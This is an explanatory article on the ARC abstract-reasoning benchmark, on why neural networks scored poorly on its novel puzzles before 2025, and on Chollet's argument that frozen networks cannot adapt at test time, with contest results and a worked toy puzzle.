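# Why deep learning failed on novel abstract reasoning tasks, and whether it can adapt at test time

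## What do ARC puzzles ask, and what makes them out of distribution?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a collection of small coloured-grid puzzles that tests whether a computer system can work out unfamiliar rules. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the change and apply it to a new grid. Most people can solve many of these puzzles without practice. Neural networks, the technology behind nearly all modern AI, scored close to zero on them for years while getting very good at translation, image recognition and games. Then the scores rose fast. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the hidden puzzles of a second, harder version in December 2026.

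Researchers still disagree about why the networks failed for so long and what the later scores mean. Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit he co-founded to run the test, argue that once training ends, a network can only relate new situations to old ones, and that scores rose once systems began adapting to each puzzle as they encountered it. Other explanations are that the networks had trouble reading the grids, or had too little data or computation.

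### Training, frozen weights and prompts

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Large networks have billions of them, and deep learning is the craft of training networks that stack many layers of this arithmetic. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output falls from the right answer, and records that error as a single number, the loss L. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program moves each weight a little that way:

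w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The factor η sets the size of the step. Gradient descent is this step repeated over a great many examples.

After training, developers normally freeze the weights. Using the network, which is called inference, then takes a forward pass, in which the input goes through the layers once to produce an output. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe training as gradually refining a curve in a high-dimensional space, and inference as approximating an answer from that curve. Static inference means taking the network's direct answer, with no search, weight updates or written reasoning.

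A language model is a network trained to predict the next fragment of a text. The user supplies the opening text, called the prompt, and the model adds a fragment, then uses the longer text to predict the next one. So a frozen model can still give different answers to different prompts, and a user can put an entire ARC puzzle in a prompt because the puzzle files are lists of whole numbers. Researchers disagree about whether a model learns anything from a puzzle in its prompt. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* quotes Chollet's view that such models are "basically frozen at inference time".

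### The format, and a puzzle to work through

An ARC grid can be any size from 1×1 to 30×30, and each cell has one of ten colours. A puzzle has about three demonstrations, each pairing an input grid with its output grid, and usually one test input. The solver must produce the whole test output, including its height and width, and gets credit only if every cell is right. Chollet originally allowed three attempts; the current rules allow two. Random guessing has almost no chance of success, because even if the solver knew the output was ten by ten, there would be 10^100 ways to fill it.

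The following toy puzzle is not from ARC and is easier than most ARC puzzles. 0 is black, 1 is blue, 2 is red and 3 is green.

```
Demonstration 1     1 0 0         0 0 2
                    1 0 0    ->   0 0 2
                    1 1 0         0 2 2

Demonstration 2     0 3 1         2 3 0
                    0 0 1    ->   2 0 0
                    0 0 0         0 0 0

Demonstration 3     3 3 0 1       2 0 3 3
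                    3 0 0 0  ->   0 0 0 3

Test                3 3 0 0
                    0 3 1 0  ->   ?
                    0 0 1 0
```

In the first demonstration, a blue L on the left edge becomes a red, backwards L on the right edge. The grid must have flipped left to right, because sliding the L across would have left its foot pointing right, and a half-turn would have put the foot at the top. The colour rule is less clear, since "everything coloured turns red" and "blue turns red" both fit. The second demonstration rules out "everything coloured turns red", because the green cell stays green. But blue is also more common than green there, so the rule might be that the most common colour turns red. The third demonstration rules that out, because green outnumbers blue three to one and only the blue cell changes colour.

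So the rule is: mirror the grid left to right, and turn blue cells red. The order of the two steps makes no difference. The answer is

```
0 0 3 3
0 2 3 0
0 2 0 0
```

A solver that only mirrors the grid or only recolours it scores nothing. Solving the puzzle takes recombination, which means joining known pieces of knowledge in a new way for a task that none of them solves alone.

### A new example or a new task

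Suppose a developer generates a hundred thousand grid pairs by this rule and trains a network on them. The test grid above would then be a new example of a known task, because the network would have trained on many similar grids. Chollet calls success here local generalization. His example is a classifier that, after training on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs, can tell the two apart in photographs it hasn't seen. By his account, machine learning had pursued only this kind of generalization since the 1950s.

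The rule behind each ARC puzzle is absent from the training data, and the solver has to find it from three demonstrations. A distribution is the pool of cases that the training examples came from, and ARC puzzles are out of distribution because the task as well as the picture lies outside that pool. Chollet aimed to test what he calls broad generalization, the ability to handle a whole category of related tasks, including ones that the system's makers could not foresee. He does not claim that ARC tests extreme generalization, the next step on his scale, which involves entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

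How far an ARC puzzle lies outside the training distribution depends partly on which features one compares. Grids, colours and notions such as mirroring recur throughout ARC. If somebody wrote enough puzzles to cover the range of possible puzzles densely, a hidden puzzle would start to resemble the training puzzles, much as a new photograph resembles those an image classifier was trained on. This risk was known in 2019, and it is why Chollet's puzzles are mostly handmade. A developer who reverse-engineered a puzzle-generating program could solve every puzzle it produced.

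### What the puzzles take for granted

Every test assumes some prior knowledge. ARC is meant to assume only what people have from birth or early childhood, and Chollet took its four kinds of knowledge from "Core Knowledge", a theory in developmental psychology. The first is that objects hold together, persist when something covers them, and affect one another by contact. The second is that some things act towards goals, so a solver may see a line in a grid as finding its way around an obstacle. The third is how to count, compare and add small numbers, which ARC keeps below about ten. The fourth is elementary geometry, which covers lines, symmetry, rotation, and inside versus outside, and includes the mirror in the toy puzzle. ARC excludes language and learned symbols, even arrows.

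ARC aims to compare people and machines fairly, so neither should start out knowing far more about the puzzles. A network with random weights has none of people's innate knowledge, so ARC includes public training puzzles from which a system can learn it. Chollet conceded that psychologists have not settled what people know innately, and that ARC may not capture it well.

### How well people do

ARC's reputation as easy for humans comes partly from small samples of capable people. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) found lower scores in *H-ARC*, for which they recruited 1,729 people online and had about ten of them try each of the 800 public puzzles. Within three attempts, participants solved on average 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the harder evaluation puzzles. Within two attempts, the number machines are now allowed,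 the averages were 72.6% and 60.2%. About a sixth of those who saw evaluation puzzles solved none of them, and a third solved every one they tried.

Many participants dropped out, so the average score on the evaluation puzzles with three attempts could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how their missing answers are counted. The participants were also online workers paid a modest flat fee, and may not have tried very hard. Still, 790 of the 800 puzzles were each solved by at least one person. "Humans can solve ARC" is therefore fair if it means that a few people can solve nearly all the puzzles between them, but it overstates what the average person can do. A machine that scores 60% on the public evaluation puzzles already does about as well as the average person.

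### Why the test must resist preparation

Chollet's insistence on new tasks follows from a definition. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, relative to its priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (the relevant information it receives while learning) and generalization difficulty (how far the situations it must handle depart from those it trained on). Schematically, each task contributes

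skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the measure averages this over tasks, giving more weight to tasks that people value more. To put the quantities on one scale, Chollet uses program length. H(s) is the length of the shortest computer program that produces s, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest one that does so when it has t to start from. Let Sol be the shortest program that solves the task well enough, S₀ the system before training, and Train the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations. Then

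priors = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | S₀)] / H(Sol)

generalization difficulty = H(Sol | Train, S₀) / H(Sol)

Experience is the sum of how much the new data at each step could shorten what remains of the solution, again as a share of H(Sol).

Suppose the shortest solution to the toy puzzle takes 100 bits. A system that already contains routines for mirroring and recolouring might need another 20 bits to select and combine them, so its priors are 0.8. If the developer sees the puzzle beforehand and stores the solution in the system, it needs no more bits, so its priors rise to 1 and generalization difficulty falls to 0. The numerator then also becomes 0, so the system gets no credit for intelligence even if its answer is perfect.

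A developer can give a system high skill at a known task by building in the answers or by piling up training data. Chollet points out that a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one could master any video game, given unlimited recorded play. OpenAI Five beat top Dota 2 players after 45,000 years' worth of play, but within days of its release to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it. High skill at a task known in advance is weak evidence of how a system would handle a different one. So the test tasks have to be new to both the system and the people who built it, a condition Chollet calls developer-aware generalization.

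The formula motivates ARC but is not used to score it. No program can compute H exactly for every string, and Chollet acknowledges as a weakness that ARC's generalization difficulty has not been measured. In practice, ARC keeps test puzzles hidden. Competitions use the private set, and entries run without internet access. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, which run on their owners' machines, so the puzzles must be sent out and might leak. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* dates the first semi-private set to mid-2024, and later versions of ARC also have both sets.

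| Version | Training | Public test | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 400 puzzles | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 1,000 puzzles | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | none | 25 games, for demonstration | 55 games | 55 games |

### The second and third versions

Keeping the puzzles private did not prevent every shortcut. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that entries to the first competition, in 2020, together solved 49% of the private set, mostly by brute-force program search, which generates huge numbers of candidate programs and keeps those that reproduce the demonstrations. The organisers also used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions and gave out an estimated 10,000 scores on them, each of which gave a small hint about the set's contents.

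ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, its designers removed every puzzle that an entry had solved in 2020 from the evaluation sets. The new puzzles combine several interacting rules, chain steps so that each depends on the result of the last, or make a rule depend on context. Some define a symbol within the puzzle. In one, coloured rectangles with holes form a key, and each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public. Each evaluation puzzle was solved by at least two people, partly because the designers dropped any that fewer than two could solve. Averaged by puzzle, 75% of attempts succeeded.

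ARC-AGI-3 replaces puzzles with turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of 16 colours. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and has to act to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number a human needs when first seeing the game (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). The ratio of human to system actions is squared, so a system that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 earns 1% for that level. For every game, at least two of roughly ten people finished it, but not everyone could. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* records one public game that all ten players completed and another that only two of fourteen completed.

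In ARC-AGI-2, the public and hidden evaluation puzzles are statistically alike, so practice on the public puzzles helps with the hidden ones. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, with little overlap in their mechanics. Leading models scored below 1% on the semi-private games at the launch in March 2026, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

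## How badly did deep learning do on abstract reasoning tests before 2025?

Neural networks had trouble with unfamiliar puzzles before ARC existed. In 2018 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published a test modeled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from 1936. A Raven puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing picture, usually from eight candidates. For instance, if the squares get bigger along each row, the right picture continues that pattern.

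### Matrix puzzles with something held back

Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, generated their puzzles with a program so they could control exactly how the test puzzles differed from the training puzzles. Each puzzle contains one to four rules, and each rule combines a relation (such as a steady increase), a type of object (shapes or lines) and an attribute (such as size or shade of grey). The networks trained on 1.2 million puzzles with their answers.

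The team tested the networks in eight ways. In the "neutral" split, the test puzzles were new but used the same rules and values as the training puzzles. For each of the other seven splits, the team left something out of training. In the extrapolation split, they left out the upper half of the range of sizes or shades, so a network that had learned about growth from small shapes had to apply it to large ones.

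Guessing gets 12.5% of these puzzles right. A network that saw only the eight candidates, and none of the puzzle, still managed 22.4% in the neutral split by exploiting regularities in the options. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, reached 42.0%. The team's own design, WReN, did best with 62.6%. It compares the pictures two at a time and gives each candidate a score. Here is how WReN did in five of the eight splits:

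| Kept out of training | WReN on new puzzles of the training kind | WReN on the test puzzles | Network that sees only the candidates, on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral) | 63.0% | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Every second size or shade (interpolation) | 79.0% | 64.4% | 18.4% |
| Certain pairs of rules in the same puzzle | 63.9% | 41.9% | 15.0% |
| Any rule about the shade of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
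| The upper half of sizes or shades (extrapolation) | 69.3% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The test sets may differ in difficulty, so comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing them within a column. On extrapolation, accuracy dropped from 69.3% to 17.2%, three points above the network that could not see the question. WReN was trained on many rules about the shade of lines, but it scored at chance when the same relations applied to the shade of shapes.

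WReN did better when two familiar rules appeared together for the first time, scoring 41.9%, and 56.3% after the team also trained it to name the rules behind each puzzle. That extra training didn't help with extrapolation, where the score fell slightly to 15.5%. A stronger network didn't necessarily fix the problem either. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) describes a later model that was nearly perfect on the neutral split but failed completely on extrapolation.

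These results don't measure a gap between networks and people, because Barrett and colleagues gave no human baseline. They left it out because people come to such tests without training on a million examples. In informal trials, people with a lot of practice could score above 80%, while newcomers often failed to answer all the questions. The team thought that anyone who could apply a rule to the shade of lines could almost certainly apply it to shapes, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

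### The first ARC contest

ARC tests programs on puzzles whose rules have been held back. Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, ran the first ARC contest over three months in 2020. The 914 teams faced 100 hidden puzzles and had three guesses per test grid. No deep-learning entry solved more than 1% of the puzzles. The winning program, by a competitor known as icecuber, solved about 20% (published figures range from 19% to 21%).

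Icecuber's program was a brute-force search that used 142 grid operations its author had written by hand, as Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) explain in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*. One operation splits a grid into its coloured objects, another picks out the object with the most cells, and others rotate or reflect a grid. The program tried chains of these operations until one fitted every demonstration. The runner-up had 50 hand-written operations and searched for chains with a genetic algorithm, which makes new candidates from the more successful old ones. Icecuber's author wrote afterwards that their solution did not seem to bring artificial general intelligence any closer.

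Chollet had predicted that program search would win, but the contest also put neural networks at a disadvantage because there was little training data. Entrants had 800 public puzzles, whereas the DeepMind team had 1.2 million, and nobody yet had a large stock of artificial ARC puzzles to train on. The 1% result shows that the networks of 2020 could not learn ARC from ARC's own data, but it is much weaker evidence about what a network could do after training on other data.

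*How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) reports that GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released the same year and had trained on a vast amount of text, scored 0%. The score depended somewhat on how the puzzles were presented. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-3 solved 20% of the training puzzles after researchers translated the grids into verbal descriptions. The training puzzles are the easiest in ARC, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The same paper cites a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ARC's public puzzles, where accuracy was 10.6% overall and 6.75% on the public test set.

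The contest record rose slowly between 2020 and early 2024, while language models improved enormously on most other tests. Combining the top two programs of 2020 gave about 31%, which was still the best result in April 2023. The record was 33% by early 2024 and 34% by mid-2024. The 34% came from Jack Cole's team, which trained its model further on each test puzzle rather than leaving the network frozen.

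### An easier test, and a wider gap

Very low scores on a hard test are difficult to interpret. A system that solves no ARC puzzles may lack the idea of counting, or it may have the idea but fail because the puzzles are complicated. If it solves one counting puzzle, it may have found a trick that works only there. Moskvichev and colleagues built ConceptARC to deal with both problems. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and made ten puzzles by hand for each, with three test grids per puzzle (480 in total). They kept the puzzles easy and varied the setting. For "same and different", one puzzle requires keeping only objects that share a shape, another requires keeping only lines that share an orientation, and a third depends on whether the two halves of a grid match. A solver that gets nearly all of these right probably has the concept.

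People averaged 91% accuracy across the 16 concepts, with a range of 83% to 97%. The study used 415 online participants and allowed three guesses per test grid. Nearly every test grid was attempted by at least eight of them. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, averaged 19%, ranging from 3% on extracting objects to 33% on finding the centre. Icecuber's program from 2020 averaged 51%. GPT-4 tied with it on two concepts and scored lower on the other 14.

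Some features of the study favoured the human participants. Moskvichev and colleagues dropped 67 of the original 482 for failing trivially easy puzzles or giving empty explanations of their answers. They also ran GPT-4 at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most likely output every time, so its second and third guesses may have added little. These two choices cannot account for a gap of about 70 points. A more serious difference is that the people saw coloured pictures, while GPT-4 received rows of digits. GPT-4 always replied with a properly formatted grid, so it could at least identify what kind of answer to give.

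People's mistakes also differed from the machines'. Many of the human errors were careless slips or near misses. For example, one participant copied an object to the right place but erased the original, which should have stayed. The machines' wrong answers were harder to interpret and often showed no sign of the concept.

### Direct prompting in 2024

ARC Prize launched its contest in June 2024. The big commercial models could not enter because the contest was offline, so the organisers tested them separately on the semi-private set, using the same plain prompt for each model and allowing one answer per test grid. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gave the first scores, for three models, and *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) added OpenAI's two new o1 models in September.

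| System | Public test puzzles | Semi-private puzzles | Minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | 8% | 4.5% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 9% | 5% | 0.3 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12.8% | 9.5% | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 21% | 14% | 0.3 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 21.2% | 18% | 4.2 |
| Icecuber's 2020 program | 39% | 17% | not given |

The o1 models are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, so their scores are not examples of static inference. o1-preview gained little from the extra computation. On the 400 public puzzles, it scored the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but took 70 hours instead of half an hour. A four-year-old search program still outscored every model in the table except o1-preview, which beat it by one point on the semi-private set but scored far below it on the public set.

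The semi-private scores are imprecise because the test has only 100 puzzles. A score of 14% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 differ by half a puzzle. Mitchell (2024), in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, also argues that the 100 puzzles in ARC's hidden test are too few for strong conclusions.

All the systems did better on the public puzzles. Language models may have seen the solutions in training, because the public puzzles and their solutions are on GitHub, and developers train language models on data from GitHub. But icecuber's program, which never trained on GitHub, had the biggest drop, from 39% to 17%. Its author may have tuned it to the public puzzles. ARC Prize also suspects that the public set is easier, in which case a higher public score does not show that a model memorised the answers.

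In the H-ARC study, ordinary people averaged 60.2% on the public set with two attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% on it with one attempt. A second attempt would have raised its score a little, but surely not enough to match the human average.

### Did direct answers stop at 11%?

At the end of 2024, ARC Prize's organisers made the stronger claim that no static-inference transduction system had scored above 11%. Transduction means predicting the output grid directly, without first finding a program that produces it. The claim has since become a main piece of evidence against "classic" deep learning, but ARC Prize (2024) listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a network with frozen weights that predicted grids, at 14% in the same round of results.

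The 11% most likely refers to systems built for ARC and scored on the private set, where Claude could not compete. ARC Prize's guide gives a score of about 10% for a language model trained on millions of artificial ARC puzzles. Cole and Osman, whose team had the highest score in the 2024 contest, report private-set results for LongT5, an openly available language model that they trained on ARC-like puzzles. With frozen weights and direct answers, the fully trained version scored 5%, and a larger version trained on about a tenth as much data scored 10%. All three scores are consistent with an 11% ceiling.

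The claim that no frozen network had scored above 11% on ARC is false if it covers commercial models. Claude scored three points higher with one attempt, where contest entries had two, and no one has described any special preparation it had for ARC. That lead is within the noise for sets of 100 puzzles, so it should not be given much weight.

Cole and Osman's own networks also scored above 11% with their weights unchanged. They rotated or flipped each puzzle, had the network answer each version, undid the rotation or flip in each answer, and took a vote. They combined this with beam search, which keeps several partial answers and drops the less probable ones. The fully trained LongT5 rose to 13% and the larger one to 18%. Under a strict definition of static inference, this doesn't break the ceiling, because the system searches among candidate answers. But the network learned nothing between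 votes, so the extra points are weak evidence that it had adapted to the puzzle.

The contest's hardware may also have kept scores low. Cole and Osman had two hours on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, which rules out anything close to the size of a leading commercial model. Their larger network doubled the smaller one's direct-answer score with far less training, which suggests that the 11% score was partly due to the limit on network size.

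### A gap without an agreed cause

Correcting the 11% figure to 14%, or to 18% with voting, makes little difference. Networks that answered directly were far behind people on ARC, and GPT-4 was even further behind on ConceptARC, whose puzzles were designed to be easy. The scores alone are not enough to determine the causes of these gaps.

Barrett and colleagues suspected that WReN failed at extrapolation partly because it could not properly perceive sizes and shades outside its training range, which would be a visual failure more than a reasoning one. The grid's layout affects language models too. In *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), their performance improved dramatically when they could try each puzzle in two formats, one listing the cells row by row and the other column by column, even though the puzzle's rule was the same in both. GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private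 puzzles when it answered directly, but 43% on the same puzzles when the researcher Ryan Greenblatt used it to write thousands of candidate programs and checked them against the demonstrations. Its frozen weights evidently held more useful knowledge than its direct answers showed.

Knoop and Chollet argue instead that a language model responds to a prompt by retrieving a program it memorised in training, and that it fails on even simple puzzles when no memorised program fits. They think this limit applies to all deep learning, including larger networks of the same kind.

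## What is the argument that a frozen network cannot adapt?

Chollet has argued since 2017 that deep learning cannot handle new tasks, and he has put the case in several ways. Together they make this argument:

1. After training, a network computes one fixed function.
2. That function works only where new situations resemble the training situations.
3. To solve a new task, a system has to recombine known pieces of knowledge after it has seen the task.
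4. Static inference does no such recombination.

Therefore static inference cannot solve new tasks, at any scale.

The conclusion that static inference fails on new tasks follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premises 1 and 2 are meant to support premise 4. Premise 2 also supports the claim that this failure occurs "at any scale", since on this view more data widens the range of tasks a network covers without changing how it handles tasks outside that range.

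### One fixed function

The first premise is true almost by definition. Once a developer freezes the weights, the same input always leads to the same calculation. Chollet's 2019 paper distinguishes an "intelligent system", which changes as it learns, from the "skill programs" it produces, each a frozen copy of what the system can do at one task. In this sense, a network together with its training algorithm is an intelligent system, while the trained network that then plays a game is a skill program. Knoop and Chollet compare skill to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect new ones.

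But a fixed function can still produce a solution that suits a new puzzle. Icecuber's search program ran the same code on every puzzle, but its input included the demonstrations, so it could find a different rule for each one. Chollet counts a program that looks at an ARC puzzle and writes a solution program as an intelligent system, and his definition doesn't require the first program's code to change. So frozen weights alone don't rule out adaptation. The argument also depends on its second premise, which is a claim about what kind of function training produces.

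### Why a network might work only near its training data

Chollet gave a geometric reason in *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 essay on the blog of his neural network library, Keras. A network turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers marking a point in a many-dimensional space. Each layer stretches or bends that space a little, and together the layers move every input point to an output point. Chollet compares this to uncrumpling a ball of paper one small movement at a time. The movements must be smooth because gradient descent has to calculate how a slight change in a weight affects the loss.

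He concluded that a network can learn only smooth mappings, and only from examples that cover the space densely. A network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to find the settings that land a rocket on the moon, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few.

Smoothness alone doesn't establish this. A straight line fitted to examples of y = 2x with x between 0 and 1 will still give the right answer at x = 1,000, but a wavy curve fitted to the same examples probably won't. Both curves are smooth, so accuracy outside the range of the examples depends on which one training produces.

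The Keras essay also made a prediction that failed. Chollet wrote that deep learning models could not learn to generate code from a description of a software product, even with millions of examples, and he put programming out of their reach "no matter how much data you throw at them". Language models now do this routinely, although many of them also reason in writing and run their code as they go, so they are more than the direct input-to-output mappings he was criticising.

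By 2019 Chollet was relying more on experiments. He described the networks of the time as similar to a locality-sensitive hash table, which looks up the nearest match to an input. Adding entries fills in more of the table, but how much an input can differ from an entry and still match it depends only on the table's similarity rule. As an example of how much data such networks need, he cited a finding that 30 million training situations were too few for one to learn to drive. He also allowed that methods derived from deep learning might eventually generalize more strongly. His 2019 claim is therefore about the networks that existed then, and it can't support "at any scale" without further evidence.

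The psychologist Gary Marcus had found a very clear example of the problem two decades earlier. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he trained small networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 of them learned to copy, but one trained only on the even numbers, which end in 0, put a 0 at the end of odd numbers too. People who see a few even examples copy the final 1 of an odd number.

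The cause lies in the training rule, which changes each weight by

Δw = η · δ · a

η is again the step size, a is the activity of the unit the weight leads from, and δ is an error signal at the unit the weight leads to. The last input digit was 0 in every training example, so a was 0 for the weights leading from it, and they never changed. For a weight that leads to an output unit, δ depends only on that unit's error. So what the network learned about copying the first nine digits did not carry over to the tenth, and training on more even numbers would not have helped.

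Marcus limited this result to two simple network designs and thought that a different design might avoid the problem. His derivation doesn't apply directly to modern language models, because they use the same weights at every position in a text, so what they learn at one position can carry over to others.

### "Memorize, fetch, apply"

The same frozen network will translate, summarise or write verse depending on the prompt, so a language model seems to do more than look up the nearest training example. Chollet replies that it still looks things up, but these are programs rather than training examples. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (October 2023), he starts from a 2013 Google project that represented words as vectors and placed words that tend to occur together near each other. He thinks language models store functions in a similar space, and calls these functions vector programs.

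*Prompt engineering in LLMs is finding the right vector program*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, quotes a post in which Chollet calls a vector program "just a very non-linear function". He says a model picks up millions of these programs as a by-product of compressing human text. One part of the prompt selects the program, and other parts supply its inputs. For example, if a user asks a model to rewrite a text in a poet's style, the program is rephrasing, and its inputs are the text and the poet. Chollet later summarized this account as "memorize, fetch, apply" in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

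Knoop and Chollet explain why such a store generalizes at all. A model with unlimited memory could be a plain lookup table, but real models have a limited number of weights, so training forces them to build new programs out of parts of old ones. This lets them generalize somewhat beyond their training examples. On this account, networks do recombine what they have learned, and premise 4 means that this recombination stops when training stops.

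The worry that a network merely memorises is older than language models. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* pointed out that someone who learned English from a huge phrase book might know how to say "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John", which is never true of a native speaker. The paper concluded that thoughts are built from parts that people can rearrange, and that the neural-network theories of the day did not include such parts. It also accepted that a network could implement a system that did. If training can produce such a network, that network could recombine its knowledge with frozen weights, and premise 4 would be false.

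If the vector-program account is right, a model should solve familiar versions of a problem and fail on unfamiliar versions that are no harder. Knoop and Chollet gave two examples from the models of 2024. They reported that models could decode a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet, when the shift was common online but not when it was unusual. The second example is the riddle "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have?" Models gave the correct answer, M + 1 (counting Alice), for common values of N and M but failed on unfamiliar ones.

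Knoop and Chollet infer from cases like these that performance "depends purely on task familiarity". They argue that scaling brings steady gains because a bigger model with more training data has memorised more of the tasks that appear in exams.

The word "purely" makes this a very strong claim. If the only evidence that a task was familiar is that the model solved it, no result could count against the claim. Testing the claim requires a separate measure of familiarity, such as how often each cipher shift appears online.

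The stored programs are also less separate than the slogan suggests. Chollet calls the store "continuous and interpolative" in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), so a slightly different prompt leads to a nearby point and a slightly different program. Some points in between could hold useful programs that never appeared in the training data. Chollet might call this interpolation, but it's hard to say where interpolation between programs ends and recombination begins.

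### Recombining a few pieces or a great many

The third premise, that new tasks require recombination, started from how people deal with the unfamiliar. The Keras essay gives the example of picturing a horse wearing jeans, which people can do by combining two things they know. In a companion essay, *The future of deep learning*, Chollet proposed that machines assemble a new program for each new task from a library of reusable subroutines, much as engineers do. His 2019 paper sketched an ARC solver along these lines. It would write candidate programs in a language of basic grid operations, keep those that fit the demonstrations, and choose among them by a criterion such as simplicity.

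Take the toy puzzle, where the rule is to mirror the grid and turn blue cells red. Suppose a network has stored one program for mirroring and another for recolouring, but none that does both. If the prompt fetches the mirroring program, the answer is

```
0 0 3 3
0 1 3 0
0 1 0 0
```

Ten of the twelve cells are right, but the two blue cells should be red.

A program search would begin with a small set of general operations, such as the seven ways of rotating or flipping a square and the 90 ways of turning one of the ten colours into another. None of these 97 operations fits the demonstrations by itself. Of the 97² = 9,409 two-step programs, exactly two fit: mirror then recolour, and recolour then mirror. Both give the right answer, and the search needs no prior example of the combination. But the number of candidates grows very fast with program length, reaching 912,673 for three steps and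 about 88.5 million for four.

Test-time training starts with a network that already contains a very large number of specialised functions. Some may approximately mirror small shapes or recolour single cells. A short run of gradient descent on the puzzle's demonstrations adjusts the weights so that, if all goes well, the useful functions work together. The network then predicts the output grid directly, without producing an explicit rule.

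In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) put these two methods at opposite ends of a spectrum. Program search does deep recombination, stacking a few generic operations into long programs, while test-time training does shallow recombination of a great many learned functions. They treat a chain of thought as a program in ordinary language, such as "mirror the grid, then turn blue cells red", which the model writes and then carries out. By their account, static inference only retrieves functions the model has already learned.

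In the 2024 contest, program search and direct prediction tended to solve different puzzles, which fits the idea that the methods have different strengths. The best single entries of each kind scored around 40%, and the top entries combined the two. But the spectrum is closer to an analogy than a theory. Chollet and colleagues offer no way to measure how deep a recombination is, and we can't tell from contest scores whether test-time training combines stored functions or changes the network in some other way.

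### How the claim narrowed

In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet included even OpenAI's o1 in their claim about "all deep learning". They thought o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, which was a real advance but still came from putting more into the training data.

Two months later, after OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, ARC Prize announced that the o series "fixes" the inability to recombine knowledge at test time. It suggested that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, probably with another model judging them, but acknowledged that this was speculation. It still held that GPT-4 could not have achieved such results with any amount of extra computation.

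In their January 2025 report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues accordingly limit their criticism to "classic" deep learning. They write that it involves "no adaptation or knowledge recombination at test time", so such models cannot grasp entirely new tasks. In a later talk, covered in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet argued more specifically against scaling up pretraining alone. His example was GPT-4.5, which was much larger than its predecessors but reached only about 10% on the first version of ARC.

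Chollet's earlier writing had partly allowed for this change. In the second Keras essay, he noted that a recurrent network, which applies the same transformation in a loop, is slightly less limited than a network that applies it once. A language model that reasons in writing also runs in a loop, and each pass reads the text that earlier passes produced. So it was reasonable to expect written reasoning to extend what a frozen network can do. But o3's success counts only against the claim that deep learning cannot adapt, not against the claim that static inference cannot adapt.

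### Three readings and what would refute them

People who say that frozen networks cannot adapt may mean any of three things.

| Reading | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | No network with fixed weights can solve a new task. | A frozen network solves many puzzles with new rules, by any method, including written reasoning. |
| Middle | A frozen network can solve new tasks, but only by searching or reasoning at test time. | A frozen network solves many such puzzles directly, with no written reasoning and no choosing among candidate answers. |
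| Weak | Direct answers failed at the scale of 2020 to 2024. | A network from those years turns out to solve hidden puzzles directly about as well as people do. |

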